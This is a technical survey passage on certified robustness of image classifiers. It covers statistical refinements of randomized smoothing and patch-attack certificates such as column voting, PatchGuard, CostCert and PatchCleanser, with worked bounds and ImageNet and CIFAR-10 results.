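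The method makes no assumptions about the classifier, but there is a small gap in the justification for its stated error rate of 0.001. Chen and colleagues include the pilot votes in the final count, so the number of copies depends on some of the votes being counted. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the defender fixed that number beforehand. They also compute the bound for whichever label leads at the end, which raises the problem of the tied labels again. Choosing the label from the pilot and drawing new copies for the final count would fix both problems with little extra computation.

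*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives a more careful way to stop early. The defender picks a radius r in advance and checks only whether the picture is certified at r, which holds if pA is above Φ(r/σ). Ten copies may be enough to show that it is not, but in other cases even 100,000 may leave the question open. The standard method doesn't then allow the defender to draw more, because the first test has already used up the permitted chance of error.

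Voráček uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true share simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so the defender can stop at any time or continue for as long as necessary. The ordinary bound doesn't allow this, because checking it after every copy and stopping at the first success would give the defender many chances to be wrong. One way to build a confidence sequence is to update the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and to allow an error probability of α/(k(k+1)) at the update after 2ᵏ copies, which adds up to α over all updates.

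For example, certifying r = σ requires pA above 0.841. If every copy gets the same label, the sequence certifies the picture after 64 copies. A fixed sample would need only 40, but the defender would have to know in advance that 40 would be enough. A picture with pA close to 0.841 needs far more copies, since the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between pA and 0.841.

Voráček proves that the number of copies is the best possible up to a constant factor. The proof needs no assumptions about the classifier, and the guarantee still applies to each picture at the stated confidence. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a version based on betting strategies was about eight times as fast as full sampling on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy. The main restriction is that the method only checks whether one radius can be certified,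 whereas CERTIFY finds the largest radius that its sample supports.

Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is slightly too cautious because a vote count can take only whole values. The new version draws a random number w between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. For a unanimous vote, the lower bound rises from α^(1/n) to (α/w)^(1/n). At w = 0.5, this increases the largest radius from 1.50σ to 1.55σ for 100 copies, but only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ for 100,000. The defender must draw w only once, because redrawing it to get a larger radius would invalidate the confidence level.

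A defender who has already certified a set of pictures and then modifies the network slightly, for instance to make it smaller, can also save computation by reusing the first certification. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) stores the random seeds and labels from that certification, runs the modified network on some of the same noisy copies, and computes an upper bound on how often the two networks disagree. If the old network gave a label to at least 99 percent of copies and the networks disagree on at most 0.5 percent, the new network gives that label to at least 98.5 percent. The radius then falls from 2.33σ to 2.17σ.

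This takes little computation when disagreements are rare. If none appear in 1,000 copies, the true disagreement rate is at most 0.7 percent at α = 0.001. The certificate still covers each picture and works for any classifier, as long as the defender adds the error probabilities of the two bounds.

### Replacing the votes with an estimate

Accelerated Smoothing, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, trains a second network to predict, from a clean image, the share of noisy copies that would get each label. It multiplies the predicted shares by 100,000 and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound as though the results were counts from real noisy copies. It also classifies 100 real noisy copies and abstains if their most common label differs from the predicted one. On CIFAR-10, this reduced certification time from 11.5 seconds to between 18 and 25 milliseconds. Preparing the training data took 180 to 190 hours,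 because the second network learns from real counts.

The bound accounts for random variation in votes, but this method uses no votes, and the error of the second network has no proven limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a mathematical basis. In their measurements, 19 to 23 percent of the test set had both radii above 0.25 and a predicted radius larger than the sampled one, by an average of 27 to 37 percent.

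Sampling slightly underestimates the radius, so a predicted radius above the sampled one may still be correct. But with 100,000 copies and radii of the reported size, the underestimate is only a percent or two, so many of the predicted radii are larger than the smoothing theorem can support. The classifier may still be robust at those distances, but the method does not prove it. The second network also has no defence, so an attacker could presumably alter a picture to make it predict a large radius.

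Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, samples from a linear approximation of the first network, so there is no second network to train. This reduced the time per picture on the A100 from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds for CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds for ImageNet. The speedup was larger on small devices, which cannot process many copies at once. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, the time for the 110-layer network fell from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds. On the Raspberry Pi, the time for the compact network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a factor of 494.

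The method computes how the network's internal features respond to each pixel, so it no longer works with a classifier whose internals are hidden. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error from replacing one approximate distribution with another that is easier to sample. But both distributions come after the linear approximation, so the proof does not cover that approximation's error. The limit also contains an unspecified constant, and the confidence bound leaves it out.

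A comparison with direct sampling casts serious doubt on the Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certificates. At a radius of zero, a certificate means only that one label gets more than half of the noisy copies. Sampling 100,000 copies can confirm this if the label's true share is above about 50.5 percent. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling found a correct majority for 8.4 percent of pictures, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 85.4 percent. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4 and 67.0 percent.

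If the figures refer to the same networks, as the description of the experiments implies, the method reports a majority for about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images where the real votes show none. A valid lower bound would make this error on at most about one image in a thousand. The method is as fast as reported, but its radii are not certificates for the smoothed classifier.

### A guarantee on average

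Zargarbashi and colleagues openly give up the guarantee for each individual picture. Their method, ProxC, approves a prediction if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of the picture is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures. The threshold must be high enough that ProxC rarely approves a prediction that would fail the full certificate.

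The method guarantees that, on average, it approves a prediction that an attacker has changed for at most 5 percent of future pictures. This average also covers the possible choices of calibration pictures, so the rate for a particular threshold can slightly exceed the limit, as it did for one threshold at 5.79 percent. The error rate may be much higher for some classes than for others. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the classifier, but the clean pictures in use must come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures.

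The experiments used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14. Ordinary smoothing certified 70 percent of predictions with 2,000 forward passes. ProxC approved 56 percent with 51 passes, 50 of them to find the label. The 5 percent limit on wrong approvals applies to all images, not just the approved ones, so up to 9 percent of approvals could be wrong. The measured rate was lower, with only 2.3 percent of all images approved without a full certificate. Running the full certificate whenever ProxC did not approve a prediction raised the approved share to 72 percent but took 829 passes on average.

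The method works less well at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 29 percent of predictions, compared with 55 percent for ordinary smoothing. To allow for an attacker, the calibration has to aim for a rate well below 5 percent, namely

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7 percent at a radius of 0.14, 0.4 percent at 0.5 and 0.08 percent at 0.75. As a margin of safety, the calibration formula adds one wrong approval to the number observed, so a threshold that makes no mistakes on n pictures still counts as having an error rate of 1/(n + 1). A radius of 0.75 would therefore take at least 1,200 calibration pictures, which is probably why the basic method has no result at that radius.

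A variant that runs the classifier on many noisy copies of each calibration picture avoids this limit. With a diffusion denoiser and a vision transformer, it approved 39 percent of predictions at radius 0.75 using 20,000 copies per calibration picture, while ordinary smoothing approved 60 percent. The defender does this computation once, before the system goes into use.

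## How can votes from parts of an image outweigh a patch?

Gaussian noise does little to protect against a patch, but a patch leaves most of the image unchanged. If a classifier combines evidence from many small parts of the image, the patch can corrupt only the evidence from the parts it overlaps. The defender can work out in advance how many parts that is and certify the prediction if the remaining evidence is strong enough.

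### The first patch certificate

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) introduced the first certificate for patches, which used a different method, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They first broke two earlier defences that tried to find the patch and remove or soften it. One of these, which smooths areas where pixel values change sharply, kept 78 percent accuracy on ImageNet against an ordinary attack with a 42-by-42-pixel patch, but only 14 percent against an attack designed to account for the smoothing.

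They then turned to interval bound propagation, a simple form of bound propagation that gives each unit a range of possible values. For a patch at a known position, each pixel value inside the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and each value outside it is known exactly. If the inputs to a unit have midpoints cᵢ and half-widths rᵢ, and the unit's weights are wᵢ, its weighted sum lies in the range

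Σ wᵢcᵢ ± Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ.

The method then applies a ReLU to both ends of this range and repeats the calculation for the next layer. The patch cannot succeed at this position if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. The image is certified only if this holds at every position.

A 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 picture. A 32-by-32 patch has 37,249 in a 224-by-224 picture, and each position needs its own pass through a much larger network. Interval arithmetic also gives loose ranges, because it treats each unit separately. If two units copy the same patch pixel, the difference between them is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer.

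The bounds are useful only if the network trains with them. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, training on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues trained on a few positions per picture, but certification still checked every position. Against 5-by-5 patches, the best model had 30.3 percent certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 47.8 percent, while a network of this design can reach about 89 percent without the defence. Chiang and colleagues conceded that the method was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

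### Counting the votes of columns

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, started from their earlier l0 certificate, which hides pixels at random and works badly against patches. With a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 image, a classifier given only 12 randomly chosen pixels has a 22 percent chance of receiving part of the patch. A vertical column 19 pixels wide has about the same chance of touching the patch but gives the classifier 4,256 pixels.

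Derandomized smoothing makes ablations of an image, which are copies with everything hidden except a small part. In the version that worked best, the visible part is a column of width b. There is one ablation for each starting position, and columns that run past the right edge continue at the left, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 ablations. The base classifier votes for a label on each ablation, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

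Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and its left edge is at position i. A column overlaps it only if the column starts somewhere from i − b + 1 to i + m − 1, which is m + b − 1 positions. In the worst case, every one of these columns voted for the winner, and the attacker switches all their votes to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two, so the prediction has a certificate if

lead > 2(m + b − 1).

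For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel columns, the patch touches 50 of the 224 ablations, and the lead must exceed 100 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 163 of the 224. With a split of 162 to 62, the patch could force a tie, which is safe only if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner.

With many labels, the winner may not need a majority. For example, 110 votes are enough if no other label has more than 9. The defender can also work out the certificate for every patch size from a single count. With 19-pixel columns, a lead of 150 votes rules out successful attacks with any square patch up to 56 pixels wide. The proof also covers patches of any other shape that fits inside a square of that width.

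Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. A 74-by-74 block shows slightly more of the picture than a 19-pixel column, with about the same chance of touching the patch. But a 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 block positions, compared with 224 column positions, and columns certified more pictures on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, column smoothing had 57.6 percent certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches and 83.8 percent clean accuracy, compared with 30.3 and 47.8 percent for the interval bounds of Chiang and colleagues. Interval bounds were still better on MNIST, with 60.4 percent certified accuracy to column smoothing's 52.4 percent. Levine and Feizi also obtained the first ImageNet results in this comparison. With 299-by-299-pixel images, 25-pixel columns and 42-by-42 patches, they reached 13.9 percent certified accuracy and 44.6 percent clean accuracy.

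### Why the certificate is deterministic

A defense that hides random single pixels must estimate the votes from samples, as Gaussian smoothing does, because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. The defender can classify all 224 column ablations and count the votes exactly, so the certificate has no probability of error.

Exact counting also certifies more images. When Levine and Feizi sampled columns at random instead of using each one once, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.4 to 50.4 percent. Part of the drop comes from sampling error, and the rest comes from treating all votes for other classes as votes for a single rival, as Cohen and colleagues did.

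When each label's votes are counted exactly, the base classifier can also vote for several labels or none, depending on which scores pass a threshold. The proof still holds because the patch can change each label's count by at most one per column it touches. Voting this way raised certified accuracy from 22 to 53 percent on MNIST, where many columns are entirely black, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

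### Removing suspicious evidence

In column smoothing, every vote requires a separate run of the network. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gets all the local evidence from one run by using a network with small receptive fields. The receptive field of an internal feature is the part of the image that can influence it. In a ResNet-50, it measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the input image, so a small patch can influence most features. In the paper's tests, an undefended ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.9 percent of ImageNet pictures when a patch covered 3 percent of the pixels.

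They used BagNet-17, a modified ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace many of the 3-by-3 ones. This reduces the receptive fields to 17 by 17 pixels. For a 224-by-224 picture, the network produces a 26-by-26 grid of features, with receptive fields 8 pixels apart. In each direction, a patch of width p can reach at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features, where r is the width of the receptive field, s is the spacing and the brackets mean rounding up. With s = 1, this is the same count as for columns. A 32-pixel patch can reach 48/8 = 6 features in each direction, or 36 of the 676 in the grid.

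That alone doesn't stop the attack. Each feature provides some evidence for each label, and an ordinary network averages this evidence, so a few enormous values can decide the result. PatchGuard therefore applies robust masking to each label in turn:

1. Set all negative evidence for the label to zero.
2. Find the 6-by-6 window of features with the most evidence for the label.
3. Remove that window and add up the remaining evidence.

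The label with the largest remaining total wins.

The proof considers one possible patch position at a time. Let t be the evidence for a wrong label outside the features that the patch can reach, and let e be the evidence that the attacker creates inside them. The total is t + e. Step 2 removes the window with the most evidence, which must contain at least e, so at most t remains whatever the attacker does.

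The attacker can also reduce the evidence for the right label, at worst to zero throughout the patch's window. Robust masking then removes the strongest remaining window. Suppose the right label has 100 units of evidence, with 20 in the patch's window and 15 in the strongest window elsewhere. The right label keeps at least 65 units. If no wrong label has more than 40 units outside the patch's window, the attack fails at that position. The image is certified if the right label stays ahead at all 441 positions of the window.

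Against 2 percent patches on ImageNet, this method had 26.0 percent certified accuracy and 54.6 percent clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.1 percent clean accuracy and an undefended BagNet-17 reached 56.5 percent, so most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the small receptive fields rather than the mask. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fields of 33 pixels gave higher clean accuracy than fields of 17, but slightly lower certified accuracy, because the patch reached more features.

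The proof fails if the patch is larger than the mask was designed for. If a patch can affect 7 by 7 features and the mask covers only 6 by 6, at least 13 corrupted features remain, and nothing limits how much evidence the attacker puts in them. PatchGuard therefore certifies no image against such a patch, whereas in column smoothing a patch one pixel wider only raises the required lead by two votes.

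A defender who is unsure of the patch size can choose a larger mask with a relatively small loss of certified accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues used a mask made for 3 percent patches on ImageNette, certified accuracy against 1 percent patches was 87.1 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for a mask made for 1 percent patches.

### Checking each position separately

The rule for column smoothing is stricter than it needs to be, because it counts every column the patch touches as a vote for the winner. Suppose at some position 30 of the 50 touched columns voted for the winner and 20 for the runner-up. The attacker can then reduce the lead by at most 60 votes, not the 100 that the rule allows for.

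*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) gives a condition that accounts for this. For each possible patch position, the defender leaves out the votes the patch can reach and calculates the lead among the rest. The certificate holds if, at every position, this lead is larger than the number of votes left out. With the same model, this condition typically certified about three percentage points more images than the simpler rule.

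BagCert combines vote counting with small receptive fields. Each feature either votes for a label or does not, so no single feature can dominate the total and no mask is needed. Training optimizes directly for the vote margin that the certificate requires, using a smooth curve in place of the yes-or-no vote to compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10, BagCert had 60 percent certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches and 86 percent clean accuracy, both slightly higher than column smoothing.

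### Better votes from vision transformers

All these certificates depend on how well a network can recognise an image from a small part of it. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept Levine and Feizi's voting rule but changed the base classifier.

A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels in each layer. In a column ablation, it therefore needs many layers to connect the top of the column with the bottom, and most of the pixels it processes are blank. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector called a token. Every token can use information from every other token in each layer, so a single layer can connect distant parts of the column. The transformer can also leave out the tokens for hidden squares, which saves computation.

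Salman and colleagues expected transformers to classify ablations better for these reasons, and found that they did. On ImageNet ablations, a small transformer (ViT-S) was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than a ResNet-50 of similar size. The table shows results for whole pictures and for patches covering 2 percent of the pixels.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
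| Derandomized smoothing, original ResNet-50 | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Column smoothing, retrained ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-S | 63.5 | 31.6 |
| Column smoothing, Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B | 69.3 | 38.3 |

ViT-B, a larger transformer, certified 24.3 points more than the original derandomized smoothing, but not all of the gain came from using a transformer. Retraining the ResNet-50 with a different column width and a better rule for when to stop training added 4.3 points. Replacing it with a transformer of similar size added 13.3, and moving to the larger transformer added 6.7. Among the larger networks, ViT-B certified 10 points more than the Wide ResNet, which suggests that the architecture matters at both sizes.

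Widening the columns to 37 pixels at test time raised ViT-B's clean accuracy further, to 73.2 percent, only about three points below that of an undefended ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy was almost unchanged at 38.2 percent. A 32-pixel patch touches 68 of these columns, so the lead must exceed 136 votes instead of 100, but this was largely offset because the base classifier gets more of the wider columns right. On CIFAR-10, wider columns raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

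With 19-pixel columns, certified accuracy falls gradually as the patch grows. For the same model and votes, it was 43.8 percent against patches covering 1 percent of the image and 34.3 percent against patches covering 3 percent.

### Certificates for a list of labels

Some systems return several labels. For example, a shopping app may show its five best guesses at the product in a photograph, and a user may be satisfied if the right one is anywhere on the list. A top-k certificate proves that the right label stays among the first k.

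Earlier methods compared the right label with each rival separately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* that this counts the attacker's votes more than once. In one of their examples, the patch touches three ablations, so the attacker controls three votes. Among the other ablations, "panda" has six votes, and "dog" and "cat" have four each. Three extra votes would put either rival ahead of "panda", so separate comparisons allow "panda" to fall to third place. But the attacker would need four votes to bring both rivals level, so "panda" can't actually fall below second.

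Their method, CostCert, computes the smallest number of votes that the attacker would need. For each patch position, let a be the untouched votes for the right label and a₁, …, aₖ those of its k strongest rivals. The right label stays in the top k if

Σ max(0, a − aᵢ) > Δ,

where the sum runs over the k rivals and Δ is the largest number of ablations that a patch can touch. A rival that is already level or ahead costs the attacker nothing. The formula counts a tie as a loss, which is the safe assumption. For k = 1, it reduces to a comparison with the strongest rival, so CostCert has no advantage when the system returns a single label.

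Zhou and colleagues ran the competing methods on ImageNet with the same ViT-B base classifier and 19-pixel columns. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, for patches covering 2 percent of the image.

| Method | Clean, top 1 | Certified, top 1 | Certified, top 2 | Clean, top 5 | Certified, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, each rival compared separately | 70.3 | 41.0 | 47.2 | 87.7 | 52.1 |
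| Votes with PatchGuard's masking | 68.9 | 43.5 | 52.5 | 85.1 | 62.2 |
| CostCert | 70.3 | 41.0 | 52.8 | 87.7 | 66.4 |

The first and last rows use the same votes, so the gain from 52.1 to 66.4 percent comes entirely from a better proof. PatchGuard's masking is still the best of the three for a single label, although it lowers clean accuracy. PatchGuard reaches 43.5 percent here, well above the 26.0 percent that Xiang and colleagues reported, so much of its earlier weakness came from its base classifier.

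### Where voting reaches its limits

Column voting cannot give any image a top-1 certificate against very large patches, even with a perfect base classifier. With 19-pixel columns, a 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 ablations. The right label keeps at most 110 votes, and the attacker can give the other 114 to a rival label. With columns of this width, a certificate is possible only for patches up to 93 pixels wide.

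Longer lists of labels can still have certificates, because the attacker has to divide the 114 votes among several rival labels. On ImageNet and two smaller datasets, CostCert certified between 29.9 and 57.3 percent of pictures against 96-pixel patches for lists of five or ten labels, while PatchGuard certified none.

Results can also be weak for smaller patches when the task depends on seeing the whole object. On a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, Zhou and colleagues' voting classifier labelled 73.0 percent of clean pictures correctly and certified 30.1 percent against a patch covering 2.4 percent of the picture. Masking raised the certified share only to 31.5 percent. Stickers on traffic signs are a standard example of a patch attack, so these results are disappointing for one of the main intended uses of such defences.

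Another limitation is that the certificate assumes a single patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises derandomized smoothing because its guarantees depend on the size and placement of the patch, whereas flaws in medical images may be irregular and spread over several regions. The certificate covers every position of one patch, but several patches require a larger lead. Two separate 32-pixel patches can touch 100 of the 224 columns, so the lead must exceed 200 votes. With two labels, the winner needs at least 213.

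Clean accuracy is lower than an undefended network's because each vote uses only a narrow part of the image. ViT-B classifies 81.8 percent of ImageNet images correctly from the whole image, about 12 points more than with 19-pixel columns. The main alternative to voting is to hide a small part of the image and classify the rest, as Xiang and colleagues do in PatchCleanser.

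## How does masking an image twice recover the right label?

PatchCleanser, the method of Xiang and colleagues, masks one small region of the image at a time and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. When the mask covers the patch, the classifier receives a clean image with a blank square on it, which good classifiers can usually still recognise. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, so it isn't obvious which masked copy to trust.

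The method starts with a covering mask set, a fixed set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it lies. For a 224-by-224 image and a 32-by-32 patch, 36 masks are enough.

### Why one round of masks is not enough

Suppose the picture shows a dog, and only mask 8 hides the whole patch. The classifier returns "dog" under mask 8. The other 35 masks leave at least part of the patch visible, so in the worst case the attacker chooses the label for each of them. If the attacker always chooses "cat", a majority vote returns "cat".

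Trusting a label that disagrees with the majority doesn't work either. While mask 8 gives "dog", the attacker can make mask 21 give "fox" and the other 34 masks give "cat". A dog with a patch under mask 8 could produce these labels, but so could a fox with a patch under mask 21, or a cat with a patch under one of the other masks. No rule that uses only these 36 labels can be right in all three cases.

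Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, uses the disagreement to flag a possible attack, but recovering the right label takes a second round of masking.

### Two rounds and three exits

PatchCleanser works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the picture under each mask in turn. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the majority label (the most frequent one) and the disagreers, which are the predictions that differ from it. For each disagreer, keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it. If it changes even once, discard this disagreer and try the next.
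3. If every disagreer fails, return the majority label.

In the example, the "fox" prediction from mask 21 fails in the second round because adding mask 8 covers the patch, and the classifier then returns "dog". The "dog" prediction from mask 8 passes because mask 8 already covers the patch and a second mask can't uncover it.

On a clean picture, all the predictions usually agree and the procedure stops after the first round. The third exit handles clean pictures where a mask hides something important. For example, a mask over the dog's head might change the prediction to "sheep". If adding any second mask gives a different label, the procedure discards "sheep" and returns "dog". Requiring every second mask to agree helps keep accuracy on clean pictures high.

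### Why no exit can return a wrong label

Let x be a clean picture with true label y, and write x ⊙ m for the picture with mask m applied. The classifier f has two-mask correctness at x if

f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in the mask set.

The two masks may be the same mask, so the condition also covers single masks. Xiang and colleagues prove that if this condition holds on the clean image and the mask set is covering, the procedure returns y for every attacked version x' in A(x).

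The attacked image x' differs from the clean image x only inside the patch. If a mask m* hides the patch, then x' ⊙ m* and x ⊙ m* are identical, so the classifier gives them the same label. They remain identical when the same second mask is applied to both.

The first exit requires all the one-mask predictions to agree. They can't all agree on a wrong label, because the prediction under m* is the correct label, y.

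The second exit can return a wrong label only if, for some first mask m, the classifier gives that label and keeps giving it under every second mask. One of the second masks is m*, and x' ⊙ m ⊙ m* is the same image as x ⊙ m ⊙ m*, which the classifier labels y. The second exit therefore cannot return a wrong label.

The third exit could return a wrong label only if the majority label were wrong. The prediction under m* is y, so it would then be a disagreer. Its second-round predictions are all made on a clean picture with two masks, so they are all y, and the procedure would already have returned y at the second exit.

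To certify a labelled test picture, the defender runs the classifier on the clean picture under every combination of two masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs and 36 single masks, or 666 runs. If any run gives the wrong label, the picture is not certified. An attacker who puts the patch under one mask of the failing pair may be able to get the right label discarded in the second round, so that the defence returns the majority label instead. The test is conservative because the attacker may not be able to produce the wrong labels this attack requires.

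The proof assumes only that f always gives the same label to the same picture. PatchCleanser removes the patch from the pixels before the network runs, whereas PatchGuard works on the network's internal features. PatchCleanser therefore works with any classifier, including one whose weights the defender cannot inspect. The defender can later switch to a better classifier without a new proof, but must recheck each certificate.

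### Building the mask set

Consider one axis of a picture that is n pixels wide, with a patch of width p and k mask positions. A mask of width m hides a patch that starts at any of m − p + 1 positions. Masks that lie s pixels apart leave no gap if s is at most this number. The patch has n − p + 1 possible starting positions, which the k masks have to share, so

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

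With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the patch has 193 starting positions. The masks are therefore 33 pixels apart and 64 pixels wide. The first five start at 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132. The sixth starts at 160, because at 165 it would run past the edge of the image. The mask at 0 hides any patch that starts between 0 and 32, the mask at 33 hides any that starts between 33 and 65, and so on. Using the same six positions on the other axis gives 36 square masks.

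Each mask hides 8 percent of the picture, so two masks hide at most 16 percent. The voting defence hides more than 91 percent when it classifies from a column 19 pixels wide.

Using fewer masks reduces the number of runs, but each mask must be larger. With two positions per axis, the masks are 128 pixels wide and each hides about a third of the picture. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, these four masks gave a certified accuracy of 44.3 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for 36 masks. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.8 to 82.7 percent. Beyond a certain number, extra masks add little, because a mask cannot be smaller than the patch.

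### Accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives results, in percent, for three kinds of network against a patch covering 2 percent of the image. The ResMLP network mixes information between image squares without convolution or attention.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
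| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1 |

The defence lowers each network's clean accuracy by less than one point. Clean accuracy is about 15 points higher than with column voting on a ViT-B, and certified accuracy is about 24 points higher. The ResNet and ResMLP have almost the same certified accuracy, although the ResNet is more accurate on clean images. The certificate depends on how well a network classifies images with missing regions, and Xiang and colleagues think this is why the transformer does best.

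They also tested the defended transformer on 1,000 attacked pictures, whose patches they had computed against the undefended network. Accuracy was 77.2 percent when the attack used one random patch location and 100 steps of optimisation, and 69.9 percent when it used ten locations and 200 steps. The certified accuracy on these pictures was 63.6 percent, so the worst-case accuracy lies between 63.6 and 69.9 percent. The stronger attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

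Certified accuracy varies greatly between classes. It was 100 percent for hamsters and African hunting dogs but 4 percent for screens and Appenzellers, a breed of dog. Images with large objects tend to do better, because a mask can hide a small object completely. If the patch itself completely hides the object, no defence could recover the label from the object's appearance.

### When the assumed patch is wrong

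The defender has to choose a patch size before building the masks. The next table shows how certified accuracy on ImageNet falls as the assumed patch grows. All results use the transformer and 36 masks.

| Patch width (pixels) | Mask width (pixels) | Share of the picture under one mask | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 8% | 62.1 |
| 64 | 90 | 16% | 46.1 |
| 112 | 130 | 34% | 20.5 |

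When the patch is 112 pixels wide, two masks in opposite corners together hide 65 percent of the image. The classifier still gives the right label under every pair of masks for one image in five. Accuracy on clean images remains above 80 percent.

Overestimating the patch size is safe, because a mask that hides a large patch also hides a smaller one in the same place. It hardly changes clean accuracy, but it lowers certified accuracy. The certification test depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for 64-pixel patches certifies 46.1 percent of images even if the real patch is 32 pixels wide.

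If the patch is larger than assumed, the proof fails. With masks made for a 32-pixel patch, a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33, so each leaves one column of the patch visible. Only 4 of the 192 starting positions on each axis have this problem, but the attacker can choose one of them.

Masks made for a 32-by-32 patch also hide a round or irregular patch that fits inside that square, but not a long thin strip with the same area. Xiang and colleagues therefore built masks for every rectangle that covers at most 1 percent of the picture, from thin strips to squares. They needed only six shapes, which measure 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5 pixels (height × width). For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide without exceeding 1 percent,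 so it fits inside the second shape. The defender combines the masks for all six shapes into one set.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49.8 percent against any rectangle covering 1 percent of the image, compared with 68.2 percent against a square of the same area. Both figures come from the same 500 randomly chosen images, so each has a margin of error of about four points. The 18-point difference is too large to be due to sampling error.

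Hiding several patches can take several masks. For two patches, the procedure uses a pair of masks wherever it used one, so the certification test has to check combinations of up to four masks. With 36 basic masks, there are 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. Certification is also considerably harder when the attacker splits about the same number of pixels between two patches. On the same 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2 percent against one 2 percent patch and 45.8 percent against two 1 percent patches.

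The four-mask condition also makes it possible to certify a picture that already contains a patch, which PatchCleanser's test can't do. Without a true label, PatchCleanser's test has to check whether all the two-mask predictions match the prediction for the unmasked picture. If a patch has fooled the classifier on a picture that had a certificate when clean, the predictions cannot all match, because a mask over the patch restores the original label.

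In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) look instead for one mask that keeps the label the same when any three more masks are added. They prove that if such a mask exists, their procedure would return the same label after any further change within one patch. Restoring the original pixels is one such change, so the clean picture would also get that label. The method is guaranteed to work on every attacked version of a picture if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every combination of four masks. On ImageNet, 38.7 percent of pictures met this condition for 16-pixel patches and 15.6 percent for 32-pixel patches, with a clean accuracy of 81.3 percent.

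### Training on masked pictures

Training the classifier on pictures with missing regions should raise certified accuracy, because a certificate requires the right label under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues do this by default, using a technique called Cutout. They cover two randomly placed squares of 128 by 128 pixels in each 224-by-224 training picture. The proof still holds because this changes only the classifier.

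On ImageNet, this raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6 to 53.0 percent, but the transformer's only from 59.4 to 62.1 percent and ResMLP's only from 53.1 to 53.8 percent. The effect was much larger on small images. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's certified accuracy against a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image doubled from 39.4 to 78.8 percent, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.3 to 97.8 percent. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, certified accuracy rose from 0.9 to 65.3 percent.

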